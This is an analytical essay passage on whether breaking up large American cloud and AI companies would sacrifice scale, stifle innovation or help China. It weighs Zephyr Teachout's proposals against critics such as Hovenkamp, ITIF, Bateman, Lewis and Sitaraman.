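Data centres and model training need scale. Microsoft's office software, Amazon's shop and Google's search engine only share an owner with a cloud business. If Microsoft sold Azure, its cloud business, the new owner would have the same buildings and chips, and OpenAI would not have to train its models twice. The Chrome evidence suggests untangling shared systems could still be expensive. Prices might also rise if the separated cloud and software companies each added a profit margin where the combined company had added only one, although rate regulation could limit the cloud company's margin. The scale objection is therefore strong against a size cap on cloud companies or model developers, but much weaker against separating the cloud from the businesses that use it.

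Having fewer developers might also make it easier to agree on safety, since four companies form six pairs that must trust each other and twelve form 66. In October 2026, Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad antitrust exemption so that they could slow development together. A lawsuit described in ABC15's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) claims that those four had already coordinated a slowdown, potentially harming paid subscribers. Hanley and Rao (2026), arguing from the anti-monopoly side in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the exemption request "a ruse" and proposed their own structure for safety talks. The movement's critics hold similar views on this point. Hovenkamp considers an agreement among competitors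 to cut research "transparently anticompetitive", and most of the antitrust experts quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, though many wanted official guidance. Teachout's cloud plan would not in itself add any developers. The number of developers also matters mainly if safety depends on voluntary agreement, since a safety law could bind twelve companies just as it could bind four.

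### Do dominant companies stop better ideas?

Teachout denies that big companies are good for innovation. In July 2021 she told Ryan Grim of The Intercept that the big technology companies were "destroying innovations", buying up competitors and choking people who might have "more exciting ideas". She called Khan's position, which she shares, "pro-tech".

She gave no figures for the choking, but Mehta's ruling later provided some evidence of it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that internet search was the "biggest no fly zone" in Silicon Valley for venture funding. A start-up called Neeva built a search engine on AI technology, then left the market because it could not get enough distribution. An Apple executive did not dispute that Google's payments had discouraged Apple from building its own search engine. This is better evidence than a forecast because it concerns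 things that happened. But the harm came from exclusive contracts and payments, which a court can restrict without breaking up a company, and Hovenkamp also wants to punish anticompetitive conduct.

AI is a partial counterexample to the claim that only large companies can provide such benefits. In March 2025 Google estimated that ChatGPT received 1.2 billion queries a day and its own Gemini app about 140 million. OpenAI, a newcomer, had beaten the dominant search company to a new product, although it relied on Microsoft's money.

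In her best-known reply, from an interview quoted in Slate's *Why Zephyr Teachout Wants to Break Up Big Tech* (2020), Teachout said "We don't know what the flowering will be" after a breakup of Amazon, but promised that it was coming. Nobody can list in advance the companies that a breakup would make room for, so it is unfair to demand the list, but nobody can check her prediction before acting on it either. Hovenkamp's warning about lost investment is also a prediction, though it at least rests on a familiar motive.

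She is more cautious about the cloud. In 2025 she wrote that high barriers to entry and "huge capital requirements" make concentration "very likely, though not inevitable". Here she accepts much of what her critics say about data centres, which helps explain why her first remedy is regulation. Her claim that concentration is "not inevitable" is again a prediction, and she doesn't estimate how many cloud companies the market could support.

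Her remedy is less suited to her other worry about the cloud, that hospitals might close and businesses might fail if one of the big three collapsed. Selling Azure to a new owner would leave just as many hospitals depending on Azure. To reduce that danger, customers would have to spread their work over several providers, or Congress would have to divide the data centres among more companies. Dividing the data centres is the part of a breakup most likely to sacrifice economies of scale.

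## Would breaking up American technology companies help China?

Some critics oppose breaking up the biggest American technology companies because the United States is competing with China. They see these companies as national champions, large domestic companies that a government protects so that they can compete with foreign rivals. Technology executives have made this argument for years. According to the Open Markets Institute's *Why Monopolies Abroad Don’t Justify Monopolies at Home* (2019), Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, warned that Chinese companies would fill the void if Washington broke up Facebook. Brookings reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, said the companies ready to replace it "don't share the values that we have".

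Commentators soon applied the argument to AI, as the law professor Ganesh Sitaraman noted in *The National Security Case for Breaking Up Big Tech* (2020), where he rejected it. The AI version holds that leadership in AI matters to national security, that only very large companies can provide it, that breakups would weaken those companies, and that Chinese companies would gain as a result. The dispute is over how much the American lead depends on the size of companies and what would happen after a breakup. Hardly anyone involved denies that AI matters to national security.

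### The case for keeping the companies whole

In *The Antitrust Threat to National Security* (2019), Jon Bateman of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace argued that breaking up technology companies could harm military contracting and intelligence. He pointed to JEDI, a cloud computing system that the Pentagon wanted for use on battlefields and under attack. The Pentagon found only two eligible bidders, Amazon and Microsoft, which were together worth $1.9 trillion. He also noted that American law can compel American companies to hand over data on suspected foreign agents, so American intelligence agencies would lose data if smaller companies lost users to Alibaba or Baidu.

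The Pentagon cancelled JEDI in 2021 and later split its replacement among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. It could therefore use several suppliers, but all four were very large. Bateman's example shows that the military needs companies able to build a worldwide network of secure data centres, but not that the same companies should also run a shop or sell office software.

Bateman did not oppose every breakup. He wrote that national security "cuts both ways", because social media platforms had helped terrorists recruit and Google had opened a research centre in China. He wanted judges and officials to design any breakup with security in mind, and Congress to hear from security experts first.

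ITIF's *America Needs Big Tech to Beat Big China* (2024) is much more hostile to breakups. ITIF reported that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Apple spent more on research and development in 2021 than the top 81 Chinese-owned companies combined. It argued that the U.S. government can't match Chinese subsidies because of the national debt, so the country must rely on these companies' spending. It called smaller technology companies "sitting ducks" for state-backed Chinese rivals.

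The spending figures don't show how much research spending would disappear in a breakup. If Amazon's cloud business became a separate company, it would keep its own revenue and could still pay for research. But it would lose access to money from the rest of Amazon, which might matter for an expensive and risky project. A breakup could therefore increase or decrease total research.

ITIF also used history to argue that antitrust had damaged American leaders:

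- In the 1950s RCA was the world's largest consumer electronics company. The Justice Department made it give away its patents, and Japanese companies benefited.
- AT&T's Bell Labs had to license the transistor cheaply, which helped Siemens and Ericsson. After the government broke up AT&T, Bell Labs declined and foreign companies came to dominate telephone equipment.
- IBM became timid while the Justice Department was trying to break it up, and its rivals overtook it.

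AT&T is the only one of these companies that was broken up. The RCA and transistor cases involved forced licensing, which gives a company's technology to its rivals, including foreign ones. A divestiture transfers a business to a new owner, and Washington could insist on an American buyer. Sitaraman cites Tim Wu, another member of the anti-monopoly movement, who credits the case against IBM with making room for Microsoft, Lotus and Apple, which were also American companies. AT&T remains ITIF's best example, although one breakup in the 1980s is weak evidence of what would happen to cloud companies now.

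James Lewis, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), was more concerned about timing. In CSIS's *Innovation and Antitrust in Competition with China*, he accepted that good research shows antitrust can increase innovation, but said the benefit takes time and China might pull "irreversibly ahead" while American companies were reorganising. He thought this risk made the situation different from the breakups of Standard Oil and AT&T, and suggested that Washington could wait some years before experimenting with antitrust.

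Lewis's argument is harder to answer than ITIF's because it could be right even if smaller companies would eventually produce better technology. But it holds only if a breakup would cause a serious delay and the United States could not catch up afterwards. Lewis gave no estimate of either.

Bateman wrote about a general "breakup campaign", ITIF attacked Lina Khan, and Lewis criticised the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department. None of them named Teachout, but their objections apply to much of what she proposes.

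### What Teachout has said about foreign power

Teachout does not seem to have published a direct answer to the argument about AI and China. She does not mention China or the military in her 2025 column on the cloud, and China did not come up when she discussed the revival of antitrust with The Intercept (2021). Bateman wrote that nobody should take a breakup plan seriously "if it ignores national security", and by that standard Teachout's cloud plan is incomplete.

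Teachout came closest to answering this criticism in *We Were Founded on Anti-Monopoly Principles* (2026), an essay for the 250th anniversary of American independence. She wrote that in 1773 the British East India Company was deep in debt, with 17 million pounds of unsold tea in its London warehouses. The Company's defenders said that its failure would set off a credit crisis and that Britain's power depended on its success. Parliament rescued it with the Tea Act, which eliminated competition from American tea merchants. Colonists responded by dumping 342 chests of tea into Boston Harbor.

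Teachout compared those defences to the arguments for bailing out banks in 2008. At the end of the essay, she wrote that today's "tech lords" promise that "a future without them is no future", and that the Company had made the same promises.

Teachout's comparison with the East India Company is a good reminder that a monopoly's defenders may exaggerate how much a country needs it. But the Company was close to failure and got special help from Parliament, while Amazon and Google are profitable and their defenders mainly want Washington not to break them up. The Company also went on to rule much of India, so its defenders may have been right that it made Britain more powerful. American colonists objected to how that power harmed them. The comparison is therefore more useful for arguing that national power does not justify private monopoly than for predicting whether a breakup would help China.

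*Trade, Monopoly, and the Fight We Can’t Let Trump Define* (Teachout, 2025) shows that she takes Chinese power seriously. In it, she asked readers to think of trade as "a global version of anti-monopoly policy". She wrote that China makes more than 90% of some key vitamins and about 90% of the active ingredients for key antibiotics, and that the United States no longer makes penicillin. China could threaten to cut off supplies over American policy on Taiwan or free speech. She argued that even an unspoken threat would make Americans less free.

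A critic could use this reasoning against her by arguing that if breakups weakened American AI companies so much that hospitals and factories came to rely on Chinese models, they would create the kind of dependence she fears. Her reply might draw on the trade essay, where she supports tariffs, government purchasing and investment to build up several domestic suppliers of essential goods. She would probably want similar help for AI companies after a breakup, though she hasn't set out such a policy.

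She has also supported keeping a Chinese company out of part of the American market. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a law requiring ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese owner, to sell the app or lose access to American platforms. In *On TikTok, the Supreme Court Did the Right Thing*, Teachout (2025) said it was a good idea to stop foreign adversaries from "owning massive communications infrastructure". Two weeks earlier, in *The TikTok Case Could Open the Floodgates to More Corporate Influence*, Teachout (2025) had described limits on foreign ownership as a normal part of sovereignty. American radio law, for example, long ago capped foreign shareholdings at 20%.

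If Congress can bar a Chinese service directly, it doesn't need to protect Facebook's size to keep that service from dominating the American market. This weakens Zuckerberg's argument as it applies to American users, but much less as it applies to customers in Brazil or Indonesia, where Congress can't control which cloud or AI model people choose.

The TikTok ruling may also help Teachout answer Hovenkamp's free-speech objection. As she read it, the Court recognised that laws about who controls a company do not directly limit speech. But the case concerned a foreign adversary, so the Court might treat a cap on American companies differently.

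Critics worried about China have a stronger case against Teachout's position on data centres than against her plan for the cloud, because it could affect the competition more. In *The Midterms Are Over, and We Won*, Teachout (2026) praised local campaigns that had blocked or delayed at least 75 AI data-centre projects in the first quarter of 2026. She called the building programme a "dictated industrial policy" that communities don't want. Selling Microsoft's cloud business to a new owner would leave its data centres running, while blocking a data centre leaves the country with less computing power unless the developer builds elsewhere.

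### Would smaller companies depend less on China?

Sitaraman gives the fullest reply to the national-champion argument. He says the big technology companies are poor champions because they are deeply involved with China. When he wrote in 2020, Google had announced an AI centre in Beijing, Microsoft had built a version of Windows for the Chinese government, and Apple made its phones in China. Facebook was absent only because Chinese officials had blocked it. China expects private companies to share technology with its military, so Sitaraman thinks American companies' work there probably strengthens the Chinese state. Beijing can also threaten a company's Chinese business to influence what it does elsewhere.

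He argues that a market with many companies would be less vulnerable. Some would find suppliers outside China or stay out of the Chinese market, and the companies would be less likely to lobby Washington for the same China policy.

Sitaraman admits that the opposite could happen in theory. A monopoly with large profits might be able to ignore China, while small companies with thin profits might depend on it. He dismisses this because the biggest companies were eager to expand there. But that doesn't show that smaller companies would be less eager, and he doesn't compare the two. His examples are also several years old. If the main worry is technology reaching the Chinese military, export controls can address it without a breakup.

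He also answers the claim that only giant companies can afford AI. A breakup might still leave companies with plenty of money, he says, since Facebook would have billions of users even without Instagram and WhatsApp. More importantly, he wants the government to spend far more on research and to create a public store of data for training AI. He says public research can explore ideas that threaten an established company's business. AT&T's management, for instance, held back recording devices its own inventors had developed in the 1930s because it feared that answering machines would reduce telephone use.

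Sitaraman's plan therefore depends on Congress funding research as well as passing a breakup law. ITIF thinks large public spending is no longer realistic. If it is right, Congress might break up the companies and then fail to fund the research.

Matt Stoller, who discussed monopoly with Teachout on a podcast in The Nation's *Monopoly v. Democracy* (2026), argues that monopolies make a country fragile. In a 2020 speech published by ProMarket, he said the Pentagon had only one domestic source for many supplies, including flares, valves and high-voltage cable, and that China could gain power over the American military by controlling a single producer. He blamed decades of mergers and the investors who moved factories to China.

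Mergers are only part of that explanation. Ten competing drug companies could all buy their ingredients from the same Chinese factory because it is the cheapest, and Teachout herself blames trade and government purchasing policy for the loss of penicillin production. Breaking up a company creates more American suppliers only if the new companies have their own factories or sources. Many competing AI developers could also still depend on one chipmaker.

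Stoller's distinction between technical scale and legal scale is more helpful. In the early 1990s, he said, General Motors was about three times the size of Honda, but its average plant made 206,000 vehicles a year while Honda's average Japanese plant made 650,000. GM was larger because it owned more factories, even though Honda's were more efficient. In AI, a huge data centre is an example of technical scale, while Amazon owning both data centres and a shop is an example of legal scale.

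Laskai and Foster (2024) also look for ways to keep the security advantages of Big Tech without relying on concentrated ownership. China has not always protected its own technology giants. Brookings contrasted Zuckerberg's warning with a penalty that Chinese regulators had imposed on Alibaba. The penalty doesn't show that restraining Alibaba made China's technology better.

### How far ahead are American AI companies?

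American AI developers have more computing power than Chinese ones, largely because of chips. China has plenty of energy for data centres, but its chipmaker Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and Huawei's best chips are less energy-efficient. Teachout did not name Nvidia as a target in 2020 or in her cloud plan, and separating Amazon's cloud from its shop would leave Nvidia, America's main chip supplier, intact. The hypothetical $50 billion cap on annual revenue would break up Nvidia, because it earns far more than that.

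Export controls also affect the gap by making it harder for Chinese developers to get the best American chips. The Biden administration pushed for controls on semiconductors, as ITIF noted, and Washington could keep them after a breakup. Part of the American advantage therefore doesn't depend on keeping the companies intact, though the controls may become less effective as Chinese chips improve.

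Despite having less computing power, Chinese developers make the best models that anyone can download and run, and these are only months behind the best American models. Lewis could say that such a small lead leaves no room for disruption. Teachout's allies could reply that Chinese companies have come this close without the American giants being broken up, so size has not guaranteed a comfortable lead.

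Neither reading shows what a breakup would do. If American companies are six months ahead, a breakup that delayed their next models by three months would still leave them three months ahead, while a nine-month delay would put China three months ahead until competition or public research helped the Americans catch up. Nobody can tell from the size of the current lead how long a delay would be, or whether customers who left a divided American company would choose a Chinese supplier over another American one.

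The delay would also depend on the kind of breakup. Selling Azure whole would keep its data centres together, while dividing them among several owners could make it harder to train a very large model.
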